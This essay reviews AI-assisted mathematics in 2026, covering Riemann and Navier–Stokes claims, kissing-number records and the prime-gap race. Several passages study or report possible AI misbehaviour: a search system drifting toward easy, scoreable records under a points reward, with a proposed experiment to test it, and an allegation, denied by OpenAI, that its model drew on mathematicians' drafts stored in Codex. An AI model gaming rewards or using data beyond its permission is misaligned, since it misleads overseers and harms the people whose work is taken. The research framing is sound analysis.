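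The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function. It does not cover every wider version, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. It requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute had not decided at the start of December whether to award the prize. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, was excited that someone had solved the problem but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

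The other famous result of 2026 is less certain. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. The proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version. Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90 year old, Navier Stokes maths problem* reported two days after the announcement that the result had not been independently verified and that the Clay institute had not accepted it. No outside verification seems to have appeared since.

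People chose both targets. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that it tried its model on all the open Millennium problems after hearing rumors that two had been solved.

### What still makes records attractive

Lean passes or fails a proof, and it would pass a proof of the Riemann hypothesis just as it passes a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. This makes it no better than a table of bounds for measuring a result's worth. A pass-or-fail result also gives a search very little guidance, as in the Korenblum run.

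OpenAI guided its Navier–Stokes system by splitting as many as 10,000 agents into groups, giving them different versions of the problem, and asking some for a proof and others for a counterexample. The agents sent one another about 2.7 million messages with partial results. A system whose models can judge a partial argument depends less on a graded score than AlphaEvolve's loop does.

Working on a problem like Navier-Stokes also costs far more than setting packing records. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing. Sander's ten circle-packing records cost $27.72, and $2 million would pay for about 72,000 such runs. A system designed to get the most verified results per dollar, counting all results equally, would still choose packings. I think cost is now a better argument for drift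 than checkability is.

Some proofs are easy, however, and can attract a search as much as easy bounds can. In November 2025 Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124 in about six hours. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* explains that the problem had two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one, which followed from a known result. Terence Tao said at the time that people were systematically scanning the remaining Erdős problems for faulty wording and other quick wins. A system biased toward easy work might therefore produce small proofs instead of small improvements.

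By contrast, OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, includes work on several named conjectures, such as Ehrhart's conjecture about the largest volume of certain convex shapes. Some of the ten results are bounds, but they answer questions that mathematicians had already asked.

### Successes without a count of attempts

Willison complained that the number of failures was missing. Including the failures could greatly raise the cost of those ten results. If one attempt in 50 succeeded and every attempt cost $2,000, each success would have cost $100,000.

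Some announcements report what was attempted as well as what succeeded. OpenAI said it had tried the Navier–Stokes system on all six open Millennium problems and a few others, so readers know that the same effort failed on the Riemann hypothesis two months before Alpöge's proof. EinsteinArena reports improvements on 11 of its 15 problems, and HorizonMath reports a solve rate for every model.

Spektrum reports that OpenAI claimed in November 2025 to have solved ten Erdős problems with GPT-5, but that the model had found existing solutions that others had overlooked.

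Anyone testing for drift needs to know about a system's failures, because drift is about where the effort goes. Failures may not matter much to the person running the search. Kyu-Hwan Lee, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaEvolve could be wrong eight times out of ten and still be useful, because its solutions are easy to check and the two correct ones could lead to new research.

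Suppose a system makes 900 attempts at conjectures and 100 at bounds, and succeeds with 1% of the conjectures and 60% of the bounds. It will have 9 theorems and 60 improved bounds to publish, so bounds will make up 87% of its published results, although they were only 10% of its attempts. Readers who see only the published results cannot tell this system from one that mostly attempted bounds.

### An experiment that would settle it

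To test for drift directly, researchers could give a current system a fixed budget, an offline library of mathematics, a numerical optimiser and Lean, and tell it only to do mathematics worth doing. They would log every attempt, including the abandoned ones. Mathematicians who did not know the purpose of the study would then sort the attempts into bounds, proofs, definitions and so on. The researchers would mainly measure the share of computing used on records in each tenth of the run.

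The tools a system is given could determine which problems it works on, so the researchers should vary them. Some runs would get ready-made scorers for 100 constants, some would get 100 open statements already written in Lean, and others would get both or neither. If the system worked on whatever it was given, the supplier's choice of tools would explain the result. A steady move toward the constants in runs with both would count as drift.

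The researchers would need to vary the reward too. One group of runs would get no reward, another a point for every verified result, and a third marks from a panel of mathematicians. If drift appeared only in the runs that earned a point per result, whoever set the points would be responsible. They would also need several runs with models from different companies, since one model's habits could be mistaken for a general tendency.

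Most of the equipment for such a test already exists. Du and Chung ran six agents for 300 ticks with no internet access and no human intervention, and published all the dialogues. The drift claim would have its first direct support if agents in such runs spent a growing share of their effort on records, with no points on offer and both sets of tools available. If that share stayed level or fell, the claim would be wrong for those systems.

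## Kissing numbers and whether a better configuration explains itself

A kissing record is a list of points, and the list proves its bound even if nobody knows why the points fit. Some records also come with a structural account, an explanation of why the configuration exists that lets a person rebuild it, generalise it or prove that it works. Kissing numbers are a convenient place to look for such accounts because mathematicians know the exact answer only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, and several AI systems have set records in other dimensions since 2025.

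### Dimensions 11 and 12

For about forty years, the best known configuration in dimension 11 had 582 points. Mikhail Ganzhinov raised the record to 592 in a 2022 preprint, using configurations generated by symmetry. In the plane, for example, repeatedly turning one unit vector by 60 degrees gives all six points of the best configuration. Ganzhinov used much larger groups of symmetries, and the same preprint gave 510 points in dimension 10 and 1,932 in dimension 14. With this method, the description of a configuration comes before the count of its points. Anyone who has the symmetries and the starting vectors can regenerate the points, and the check is shorter because all the points generated from one starting vector have identical surroundings.

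AlphaEvolve reached 593 in May 2025. A computer can check all 175,528 pairs of points, but nobody seems to have published a rule that produces the 593 points, or an explanation of why there is room for a 593rd.

The next gains came in 2026 from agents on the public leaderboard EinsteinArena, as Bianchi and colleagues describe. Several agents spent a long time refining one layout of 594 points whose overlap penalty was about 0.156. Another agent then submitted a quite different layout with a penalty of 0.0119. A third, KawaiiCorgi, replaced the leaderboard's score with a smoother one that standard least-squares software could minimise, which led to the near miss that rounding turned into a valid configuration. KawaiiCorgi tried rounding because most of the inner products were very close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1.

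Those whole numbers were the first sign of structure. Bianchi and colleagues had agents extend the method, which worked fairly easily up to 600 points. The configurations with 594 to 600 points all shared the same 496 vectors. This led the agents to look for exact coordinates in a larger algebraic family, where they found a configuration with 604 points. Structure of this kind, such as repeated distances, symmetry, or a resemblance to known lattices, made up 34% of the agents' discussion of the problem. The agents had only a partial explanation of the structure, but it helped them find the 604-point configuration.

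Yang and colleagues report that later work in the Station, the multi-agent research environment, produced exact 604-point configurations and structural theorems. These results do not appear in a table of records because the bound stayed at 604.

Nobody knows whether the lower bound of 604 is close to the true kissing number in dimension 11. *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (Cohn and Li, 2024) lists an upper bound of 868. Raising the lower bound from 582 to 604 closed about 8% of the gap to that upper bound (22 out of 286).

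Dimension 12 had no part in the recent run of improvements until June 2026, when *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) raised the record from 840 spheres to 841. Three months later, *A quaternionic construction behind 841-point kissing arrangement in R^12* (2026) gave a compact description of the underlying 840-point arrangement using quaternions, which have four coordinates each, so three of them make a point in dimension 12. The paper argues that constructions matter as much as the numbers they give. It warns that a file of coordinates can be easy to check but hard to compress into a short description, though it also calls EinsteinArena's 604-point record a particularly attractive example.

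### Searching for the inner products first

Ma, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, present PackingStar, a system that looks for the inner products between points before it looks for the points themselves. (The Tao here is Théo Tao Zhaowei, not Terence Tao.)

Every configuration has a Gram matrix, a square table whose entry in row i, column j is the inner product of points i and j. For the six points in the plane, each row contains one 1, two entries of 1/2, two of −1/2 and one −1. The table determines the configuration up to rotation and reflection, so finding a valid table is equivalent to finding the points. A valid table has 1s on its diagonal and no entry above 1/2 anywhere else, and some set of points in the required dimension must produce it. For example, three unit vectors whose mutual inner products are all 1/2 exist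 in three dimensions but not in the plane.

PackingStar treats filling in the table as a cooperative game between two players. The Filler proposes a new point by adding a row and a column that list its inner products with the existing points. The Corrector reviews the whole table and removes low-rated rows and columns, so an early mistake need not ruin the game. Reinforcement learning trains both players to increase a shared reward, the final size of the table. The game is manageable because large configurations often use only a few different inner products, so the Filler can choose from a short list.

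### Lifting points into a new dimension

PackingStar's results in dimensions 25 to 31 start from the Leech lattice, whose 196,560 shortest vectors give the best possible configuration in dimension 24. If we add a 25th coordinate and set it to zero, these points lie on the equator of a larger sphere. We now choose a set B of them and replace each point x in B by two points,

(√3/2 · x, 1/2) and (√3/2 · x, −1/2),

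one above the equator and one below.

The new points fit if x·y ≤ 1/3 for every two different points x and y in B. Lifted to the same side, two such points have inner product ¾(x·y) + ¼, which is then at most 1/2. The two copies of a single x have inner product ¾ − ¼ = 1/2. A lifted point and a point still on the equator have inner product at most √3/4, or about 0.433. Two points replace each point in B, so the total grows by the size of B. We can also add the two poles, which have inner product at most 1/2 with every other point.

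With more new coordinates, a point can be replaced by three points instead of two, if no two points in its set have an inner product above 1/4. The practical question is how large such a set of Leech vectors can be. *Improved Lower Bounds for Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 25 Through 31* (Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016) had already raised the lower bounds in these dimensions by building on the Leech configuration.

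The best set before PackingStar had 488 vectors. PackingStar collected many different sets of that size and found a highly symmetric one. Part of that set belonged to an optimal configuration for a related problem in dimension 16, and when the system restarted its search from that part, it reached 496 vectors. The 496-vector sets differ in detail, but each contains 28 blocks of 16 vectors, with every block lying in an eight-dimensional subspace, and one block of 48 vectors that spans all 24 dimensions.

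The eight extra vectors raised the bound in dimension 25 from 197,048 to 197,056. In dimension 31, PackingStar fitted in 42 separate sets of 496 vectors, and the bound rose by 5,476 to 238,350. Gaining eight vectors per set had a larger effect in higher dimensions because the construction could use many such sets.

Ma and colleagues write that all their results have been independently validated. Yang and colleagues, an outside group, have since tested at least part of that claim. They took five of the 496-vector sets from PackingStar's public data and checked all 122,760 inner products in each with two separate programs.

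Some of PackingStar's other results support the claim that it finds structure. In a version of the problem where inner products may not exceed 1/4, it found a configuration of 81 points in dimension 12, which led to others with 405 points in dimension 20 and 567 in dimension 21. People studying the data then built a configuration of 142,155 points in dimension 78 and found that the three smaller ones are sections of the same larger structure.

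Its configuration in dimension 13 has 1,146 points, short of the overall record of 1,154. It does beat the best earlier "rational" configuration, which dated from 1971 and had 1,130.

### Nineteen records in one preprint

The nineteen lower bounds that Yang and colleagues got from Qiushi Engine in September 2026 beat the old ones by 1 to 8,736 points.

| Dimensions | What changed | Points gained |
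|---|---|---|
| 25 | A layer of 552 points moved | 1 |
| 27 | A better choice of points to lift | 1 |
| 32 to 37, and 39 | Better codes and sign patterns | 128 to 7,552 |
| 38 | Points from a second lattice shell | 288 |
| 43 | A better slice of a 48-dimensional lattice | 8,736 |
| 45 | A better projection from a 48-dimensional lattice | 252 |
| 49 to 55 | A larger set of points to lift | 16 to 1,410 |

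The largest gain relative to the size of the configuration was 1.0%, in dimension 39. The one-point gain in dimension 25 was 0.0005%.

Several of these results built on other people's records. A public repository kept by Alexey Kravatskiy supplied the starting configurations in dimensions 25 and 38 and the set that Qiushi Engine enlarged for dimensions 49 to 55. In dimension 33, the system improved a code, here a collection of groups of eight coordinates in which no two groups share more than four. Each group contributes 128 points. The last improvement removed nine groups and inserted ten, although adding any one of the ten alone might have required removing an existing group, for no net gain.

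### Making room for one more point in dimension 25

The smallest gain has one of the clearest explanations. Let every point lie at distance 2 from the centre, so that two points fit together when their inner product is at most 2. Let n be a particular unit direction in the original 24 dimensions. The new point is

Q = (√3 n, −1),

where the last number is the 25th coordinate.

The obstacle is a layer of 552 points on the equator, all equally far along n. Each has the form (r + hn, 0), where r is perpendicular to n and h = √1.5, or about 1.225. Its inner product with Q is √3 × 1.225, or about 2.121, which is too large. Deleting 552 points to add one would be pointless, so the construction tilts the whole layer by replacing each of its points with

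(r + cn, d), where c² + d² = 1.5.

Two points in the layer, with perpendicular parts r and r′, have inner product r·r′ + c² + d². Since c² + d² is always 1.5, the tilt leaves every distance within the layer unchanged. The inner product with Q becomes √3c − d, which equals 2 when c ≈ 1.220 and d ≈ 0.112, a tilt of about 5.3 degrees.

The tilted points must also fit with the rest of the equator. Before the tilt, every point r + hn in the layer has a partner r − hn in the Leech lattice, which is already missing from the starting configuration. After the tilt, the moved point's component in the original 24 dimensions lies on the line segment between these two Leech vectors. Any other point on the equator has an inner product of at most 2 with both ends of the segment, and therefore with every point in between.

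Two points off the equator were still in the way, so the system replaced them with two others. The final count is 197,579 + 1 = 197,580. Yang and colleagues prove that, for this Q and this kind of tilt, any construction must change at least two points off the equator.

The argument explains why Q fits against the layer, and the same kind of tilt could help elsewhere. The two replacement points are less illuminating. They come from a data file, and the preprint confirms that they fit by calculating rigorous upper bounds on their inner products with every other point.

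### A second shell in dimension 38

The public configuration in dimension 38 had 591,612 points. It used the shortest Leech vectors in 98,280 opposite pairs, with six lifted points for each pair, and 1,932 further points that are nonzero only in the 14 new coordinates, the same number as in Ganzhinov's record in dimension 14. The configuration had no points on the equator, where all 14 new coordinates are zero, but searching the shortest vectors for more directions would have seemed hopeless because it already used all of them.

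Qiushi Engine tried the Leech lattice's next shell, the vectors that are slightly longer than the shortest ones. Suppose we scale the lattice so that the shortest vectors have squared length 32 and the next have 48. If u is a shortest vector and v is in the second shell, then u − v is a nonzero lattice vector, so its squared length is at least 32. Therefore

32 + 48 − 2(u·v) ≥ 32, and u·v ≤ 24.

A lifted point has u/√48 as its first 24 coordinates, and a second-shell vector v gives the new point v/√48 on the equator. Their inner product is (u·v)/48, which is at most 1/2, so every second-shell vector is compatible with every lifted point. Each is also perpendicular to the other 1,932 points. The only remaining problem is to choose second-shell vectors that are compatible with one another. The search first found 142 opposite pairs and then 144, which gave the 288 extra points.

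The same analysis shows that the idea does not extend to the next shell, where vectors have squared length 64 and each conflicts with 46 shortest vectors. Yang and colleagues prove that no vector from this shell can be added to the original configuration on the equator.

### Which ideas carry over?

The second-shell argument works for other lattices because it uses only the length of the shortest nonzero vector. Applying it elsewhere would require a lifted configuration with an empty equator and a shell of suitable length, and compatible vectors would still have to be found by search. The lifting argument is even more general, since it starts from any kissing configuration that contains suitable sets.

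The new record in dimension 43 has a stronger explanation. Yang and colleagues take a 48-dimensional lattice with 52,416,000 shortest vectors and keep those perpendicular to a five-dimensional subspace. The remaining vectors lie in 43 dimensions and are still at least 60 degrees apart. The previous record, with 2,545,056 points, came from the same general kind of slice. The new slice comes from a different lattice, and its five-dimensional subspace sits inside an enlarged copy of the eight-dimensional E8 lattice. They prove that this arrangement leaves exactly 2,553,792 vectors in any 48-dimensional lattice of the relevant type that contains such a copy of E8. The two five-dimensional subspaces have the same internal geometry, so the gain of 8,736 comes from how the new one sits in its lattice.

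The theorem extends to a formula for eight slices, in dimensions 40 to 47, but only the slice in dimension 43 set a record. In dimension 45 the formula gives 6,688,960 points, well below the 7,380,090 that Qiushi Engine got by another method. Scoring the formula by records would credit it for only one of the eight dimensions it explains.

People have also produced reusable constructions for kissing numbers. Cohn and Li improved the lower bounds in dimensions 17 through 21, and Ho later combined their techniques with a better error-correcting code to raise the bound in dimension 19 from 11,692 to 11,948.

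### How long did the records last?

Qiushi Engine added one point to the public record of 197,579 in dimension 25. By then, PackingStar's configuration of 197,056 points was more than 500 below the record. In the same month, Takhanov and Yun (2026), in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31*, also moved lifted points but kept the points on the equator fixed.

All seven of Qiushi Engine's records in dimensions 49 to 55 lasted less than six weeks. On November 3, *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (Kamenetsky, 2026) beat them by between 232 and 15,168 points, roughly ten to fifteen times Qiushi Engine's own gains. An AI agent wrote the code, ran the searches and prepared the manuscript, while Kamenetsky proposed the approach and reviewed the results.

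The method applied the same lift to the 48-dimensional lattice. It needs a large set of opposite pairs, called lines, whose inner products are small enough to share a height. Kravatskiy's set had 7,069 lines and Qiushi Engine's had 7,077. Kamenetsky enlarged the set to 7,193 by repeatedly replacing a few lines with a larger number, and also chose better rotated copies of the set to use together. A single extra line can improve the bounds in all thirteen dimensions from 49 to 61, so thirteen new entries in a table may reflect only one or two improvements. The searches were still finding lines when they stopped.

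Kamenetsky's paper also partly checks Qiushi Engine's work independently. Its programs confirm in exact arithmetic that the enlarged set of lines meets the condition for lifting, but the paper takes the lifting theorem from Yang and colleagues. The theorem's proof is short enough to check by hand. There seems to be no comparable check for the other twelve dimensions, but the preprint supplies data and programs for all of them.

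Symmetry can make a record in a low dimension useful for setting one in a much higher dimension. To reach dimension 59, Kamenetsky combined the 48-dimensional lattice with a 604-point configuration in dimension 11, whose points form 302 opposite pairs. Each pair allows another copy of the set of lines, which can add as many as 14,388 points in dimension 59. The 841-point record in dimension 12 can't be used this way because its points do not all come in opposite pairs, so Kamenetsky used an older configuration with only 756 points. AlphaEvolve's 593 points could not all have been in opposite pairs either, since 593 is odd.

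In dimension 55, about 98% of the gain over the simplest construction came from a general idea, and the rest from later tuning. Placing the best seven-dimensional configuration alongside the 48-dimensional one gives 52,416,126 points. The first use of the lift, a general construction that people had already applied to the Leech lattice years earlier, raised that to 53,299,730. The two newest records came when Qiushi Engine added 1,410 points and Kamenetsky another 15,168.

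## Prime gaps and whether a smaller number means a new idea

A record on prime gaps needs a proof about infinitely many primes, not just a list of points like a kissing-number record. Nobody has proved the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Number theorists therefore look for the smallest H for which they can prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most H apart. The best value was 246 from 2014 until August 2026. Between 31 August and 3 September it fell to 240, then 212, then 186, and the last two values came from AI companies.

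The size of a drop in H is a poor guide to how much is new in the proof. No program can lower H just by moving points around, but each proof also includes a large numerical search, so an improvement may not contain a new idea.

### How a set of shifts bounds the gap

The proofs start from a set of shifts, such as (0, 2, 6). Adding these to a whole number n gives n, n + 2 and n + 6, and the proofs concern how many of the three are prime. When n = 11, all three are prime (11, 13 and 17). With the shifts (0, 2, 4), all three are prime only for 3, 5 and 7, because one of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3.

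A set of shifts is admissible if, for every prime p, its members miss at least one remainder when divided by p. The numbers in (0, 2, 6) leave only the remainder 0 when divided by 2, and only 0 and 2 when divided by 3. Three numbers can't cover all the remainders of a larger prime, so the set is admissible. The set (0, 2, 4) is not admissible, because its members leave all three possible remainders when divided by 3.

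Suppose someone proves that, for every admissible set of k shifts, adding n to each shift gives at least two primes for infinitely many n. Those primes differ by at most the width of the set, which is its largest member minus its smallest. H is then at most the width of the narrowest admissible set of k shifts, so the aim is to make k as small as possible.

To find two primes, one gives each n between x and 2x a nonnegative weight and calculates the weighted average number of primes among the shifted numbers. If the average is above 1, some n must have at least two primes among its shifted numbers, because the count is always a whole number. Equal weights make the average too low. Among numbers with about 100 digits, roughly one in 230 is prime, so 50 shifted numbers would include about 0.2 primes on average. The weights have to favor values of n whose shifted numbers have no small prime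 factors, and still be simple enough that one can calculate the average.

That calculation depends on how evenly primes fall among the possible remainders. When divided by 10, for example, primes leave remainders of 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem proves this evenness, on average, for divisors up to nearly √x. Proving it for larger divisors gives more weights to choose from.

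The best weights are those that maximise a ratio of two integrals, which must exceed 4 if the proof uses only Bombieri–Vinogradov. Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, lists the best ratios from the 2014 work as 3.936 for 50 shifts, 3.986 for 53 and 4.002 for 54. A search can use this ratio as a score and improve it gradually, even though H changes only when the ratio passes 4 with fewer shifts. These ratios alone would have given an H of 270, the width for 54 shifts, but a trick that slightly enlarges the range of weights made 50 shifts enough.

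### From 70 million to 246

By 2005, Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had developed the averaging method, which would give a finite H if anyone could prove evenness for divisors any amount beyond √x. In 2013 Yitang Zhang did so for smooth divisors, which have only small prime factors. His argument needed 3,500,000 shifts, as the AMS blog reported, and gave H ≤ 70,000,000. James Maynard, in an interview with Plus' *find gap*, described this as going from infinity to 70 million.

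Other mathematicians began lowering the number at once. The Polymath wiki's *Bounded gaps between primes* records that on 1 June 2013 Terence Tao cut it from 42,342,946 to 42,342,924, a change listed in the table as a "tiny improvement". Within two days, a different way of handling the shifts had brought it below 5 million. The Polymath project, an open online collaboration that Tao proposed that week, lowered it to 4,680 by sharpening Zhang's argument.

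Maynard then found a better family of weights, with a separate variable for each shift, and Tao independently reached slightly weaker results. The new weights needed only Bombieri–Vinogradov, so Maynard could prove H ≤ 600 without Zhang's difficult estimates. A second Polymath project optimised his method and reached 246 in 2014. Every later record uses Maynard's weights, even though his step from 4,680 to 600 reduced H by a factor of less than 8, compared with about 15,000 from sharpening Zhang's argument.

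### The smallest possible improvement

Zhang's estimates allow divisors beyond √x but restrict which ones can be used. For pairs of primes, the Polymath project found that this restriction weakened the result more than the larger divisors improved it. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, uses weights that keep every divisor Bombieri–Vinogradov can handle and add a range of larger ones, where she limits the size of the large prime factors.

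Zhang-type estimates require a divisor to split into factors of particular sizes, and the smooth part of such a divisor makes this manageable. *A new bound for small gaps between primes*, by Charton, Hong and colleagues, compares the small prime factors to small change, since multiplying by them one at a time brings a product close to any required size. The existing estimates did not cover Stadlmann's mixed divisors, so she also had to prove versions with looser conditions.

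She reduced the number of shifts from 50 to 49, and H from 246 to 240. Her idea was the first new one on the problem in twelve years, and it lowered the record by 2.4%, the smallest improvement possible by this route. But she used polynomials of degree at most 21, whereas the Polymath project had gone up to 27, and even degree 21 took days of computing. She believed her method could go further and presented 240 as a "proof of concept", citing limited time and resources.

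### Four days of records

On the morning of 3 September, the start-up Axiom Math announced a proof by Charton and colleagues that H ≤ 212. They credit the analytic ideas to Stadlmann. They kept the exact conditions that her estimates need instead of simplifying them, checked those conditions over the whole range of possible divisors, and treated divisors close to √x more carefully. They also ran a large parameter search on a computing cluster. Their final ratio for 45 shifts was 4.00438.

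OpenAI published its bound of 186 a few hours later. In an interview with 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, the OpenAI researcher and statistician Weijie Su says that an internal version of the company's GPT-6 Astra model first improved the bound from 246 to 240 on 15 August. It soon reached 188 and later 186. Su is also the main source for Anthropic's bound of 188, which he places just after Axiom's announcement. It is unclear whether Anthropic's bound came before or after OpenAI's. Some early coverage got the figures wrong. For example, *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子* (梦晨, 2026) gives Anthropic's result as 260, which would have been worse than the 2014 record.

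A day later, Sharifi (2026) posted *Prime gaps at most 182*, which claims a still smaller bound. He had prompted GPT-6 Astra to write the manuscript, and no independent check of it seems to have appeared.

| H | Shifts | Who | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 246 | 50 | Polymath | 2014 |
| 240 | 49 | Stadlmann | 31 August 2026 |
| 212 | 45 | Axiom Math | 3 September |
| 188 | 41 | Anthropic | about 3 September |
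| 186 | 40 | OpenAI | 3 September |
| 182 | 39 | GPT-6 Astra, prompted by Sharifi | 4 September |

The widths do not shrink evenly. Going from 50 shifts to 49 reduces the minimum width by 6, and going from 42 to 41 reduces it by 8, but going from 41 to 40 reduces it by only 2. Small sets are uneven too. The narrowest admissible set of three shifts has width 6, the narrowest set of four, (0, 2, 6, 8), has width 8, and the narrowest set of five has width 12. The sizes of these jumps depend on remainders, not on how hard it is to prove that k shifts are enough.

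Su says that reaching 188 went fairly smoothly and that the step from 188 to 186 took the most work. 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's abridged log of the model's reasoning, describes an attempt with 41 shifts that stalled at a ratio of 0.997, which had to exceed 1. The model then changed the conditions on how divisors factor. Since reaching 188 requires 41 shifts, this stall is hard to reconcile with Su's memory of fairly smooth progress to 188, unless the stall came earlier.

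The main new ingredient was a condition that the OpenAI paper calls triple dense divisibility. Expanding the square of the weights combines two divisors into one, and earlier arguments restricted each divisor separately. The new condition allows one divisor to have a large prime factor if the other has small ones, which makes more weights usable. Su calls this a substantial technical advance but says that 186 is not a large breakthrough, because the result stays within the existing sieve, and he expected someone to beat it soon.

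Lean checked only part of the proof. By Su's account, the Lean version assumes two known estimates from the literature and a set of numerical bounds, and separate programs checked the numbers. A reader on Hacker News quoted a note in OpenAI's repository that there had been "no independent human semantic review". Later that autumn, Lewulis credited Stadlmann with the bound of 240 and mentioned claimed improvements in several other preprints.

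### A much larger drop from a simpler change

The size of a gain can be misleading, as a related record shows. Let H₂ be the bound for three consecutive primes, measured from the first to the third. The Polymath project obtained 398,130, and Stadlmann's earlier work lowered it slightly to 396,504. Lewulis reduced it by 92%, to 31,140, without using any Zhang-type estimate.

Lewulis did it by changing the functions used to build the weights. He replaced high-degree polynomials in many variables with a polynomial in the sum of the variables, divided by a product of terms 1 + at, one for each variable t. Maynard had used similar products to study very large k. The product form allows the Laplace transform to reduce an integral in thousands of variables to an integral in one, an approach that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested to Lewulis. The new functions raise the ratio only from 3.936 to 3.937 at 50 shifts,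 but from 4.464 to 4.576 at 100 shifts, and the bound on H₂ needs 3,438 shifts.

The old value of H₂ was far from what the sieve could give, partly because polynomials are a poor tool when k is large. Lewulis also proved a lower bound on the ratio for all sufficiently large k, within about 0.274 of the known upper bound. That result, unlike the new value of H₂, shows how little room remains for improving the weights in the basic version of the method.

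### Why the method stops at 6

Under a strong enough assumption, three shifts are enough. The generalised Elliott–Halberstam conjecture implies that primes and certain similar sequences fall evenly among remainders for divisors up to nearly x, far beyond √x. The Polymath project proved that if this conjecture is true, then H ≤ 6, the width of (0, 2, 6). Even the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved in November, gives this evenness only up to about √x, where Bombieri–Vinogradov already gives it on average.

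A bound of 2 would require the two shifts (0, 2), where the parity obstacle limits the sieve. Counting repeats, a prime has one prime factor and 15 = 3 × 5 has two. We can discard every n for which the counts for n and n + 2 are both even or both odd, and give the remaining values of n double weight. The pair 15 and 17 stays because its counts are 2 and 1. Every pair of twin primes, such as 11 and 13, is removed because both counts are 1.

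As far as anyone can tell, the surviving numbers are spread among remainders as evenly as before. A sieve that uses only this evenness can't distinguish the new collection from the original, so if it could prove that the original contains twin primes, it would also prove that the new collection does, which is false. This argument fails with three shifts, because at least two of any three counts are both even or both odd.

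Su also distinguishes lowering H from proving the conjecture. He doubts that the method used to reach 186 will bring H below 100, and thinks an unconditional single-digit bound would require a fundamental improvement in the sieve. Finer numerical optimisation will not remove the parity obstacle.

### The dispute over the race

Stadlmann had worked on the problem for two years without AI. 梦晨, citing Wikipedia, reports that she had a first proof months before she posted it and was trying to strengthen the result. She released what she had after hearing that OpenAI was about to announce something on the same problem, and said she could not compete with a company's computing power.

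The rumour was public by 22 August, when the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote that an AI company was allegedly holding back a significantly better bound for marketing purposes. Su's account partly supports this. He says that OpenAI had verified its proof and finished its paper before Stadlmann's preprint appeared. The announcement came alongside the launch of GPT-6 Astra, but Su doesn't explain the delay.

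The complaint that companies raced to improve on a young mathematician's method fits Axiom more clearly than OpenAI. Axiom improved her argument within three days after it appeared and said so in its abstract. If Su's dates are right, OpenAI's model had passed 240 two weeks before her preprint. But those dates come only from OpenAI, and its paper cites hers as "forthcoming", so the company knew her paper was coming.

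On 3 September, theHigherGeometer quoted Tao calling the episode an "unedifying spectacle". According to Mint, Tao was relieved that Stadlmann had published before the problem was "contaminated". In a post of 8 September, Tao (2026) argues that promising problems have become the scarce resource, because even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a huge AI effort before the original project has reached its potential. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing research directions. He also criticises AI companies for not disclosing their negative results, because without them nobody can tell which problems are still hard for AI.

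In an earlier race over prime gaps, mathematicians were competing to lower Zhang's number within a week of his 2013 announcement, and one of them called it "ambulance chasing", according to a magazine profile quoted in MetaFilter's *Where is the door?*. Tao proposed the Polymath project to replace that race with cooperation. But Zhang had finished his work and regarded lowering the number as a technical matter that didn't interest him, whereas Stadlmann was still working on a stronger bound.

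Tao's point about rumours also applies to OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which began with a rumour. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that OpenAI traced it to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had been working on a related fluids problem. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had drawn on their drafts, which they had stored in its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI denies accessing their data for the proof, and says it offered them a simultaneous release and recognised that their work came first.

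*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration by 25 Fields medallists that using mathematical problems as a benchmark harms mathematics and its community. The Hindustan Times reports in *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* that OpenAI has since helped assemble an independent group of mathematicians to advise it.

### What the race cost and what it gave

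Axiom's main contribution was to reach a number sooner than Stadlmann might have reached it herself. Chip.pl reports that mathematicians consider 212 close to what her method would have given with more time and computing power. OpenAI's condition on divisors contributes more, because other people can use it. Lewulis mentions a preprint that lowers H₂ again, to 20,370, using methods from one of the papers claiming a better bound on H, so at least one of those papers contributed reusable methods as well as a bound.

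Stadlmann kept the credit for the idea, since Axiom's abstract opens with her theorem. But her record lasted three days, and she lost the chance to publish the stronger version first. That loss can matter more to someone early in a career than to the subject as a whole. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that Tao is concerned young mathematicians may lose years of work this way. *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (Buckmaster, 2026) argues that older colleagues have a duty to protect the ideas of students and postdocs and to recognise their contributions.

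In a post of 5 September, Tao (2026) proposes that AI companies compete to be first to announce a new mathematical insight rather than first to solve an open problem. By that standard, Stadlmann's bound of 240 would have beaten Axiom's bound of 212, and OpenAI would have had to lead its announcement with the condition on divisors.

Nobody seems to have measured whether mathematicians have become more secretive since September. Stadlmann responded to the rumour by publishing sooner, with a weaker bound than she thought her method could give.

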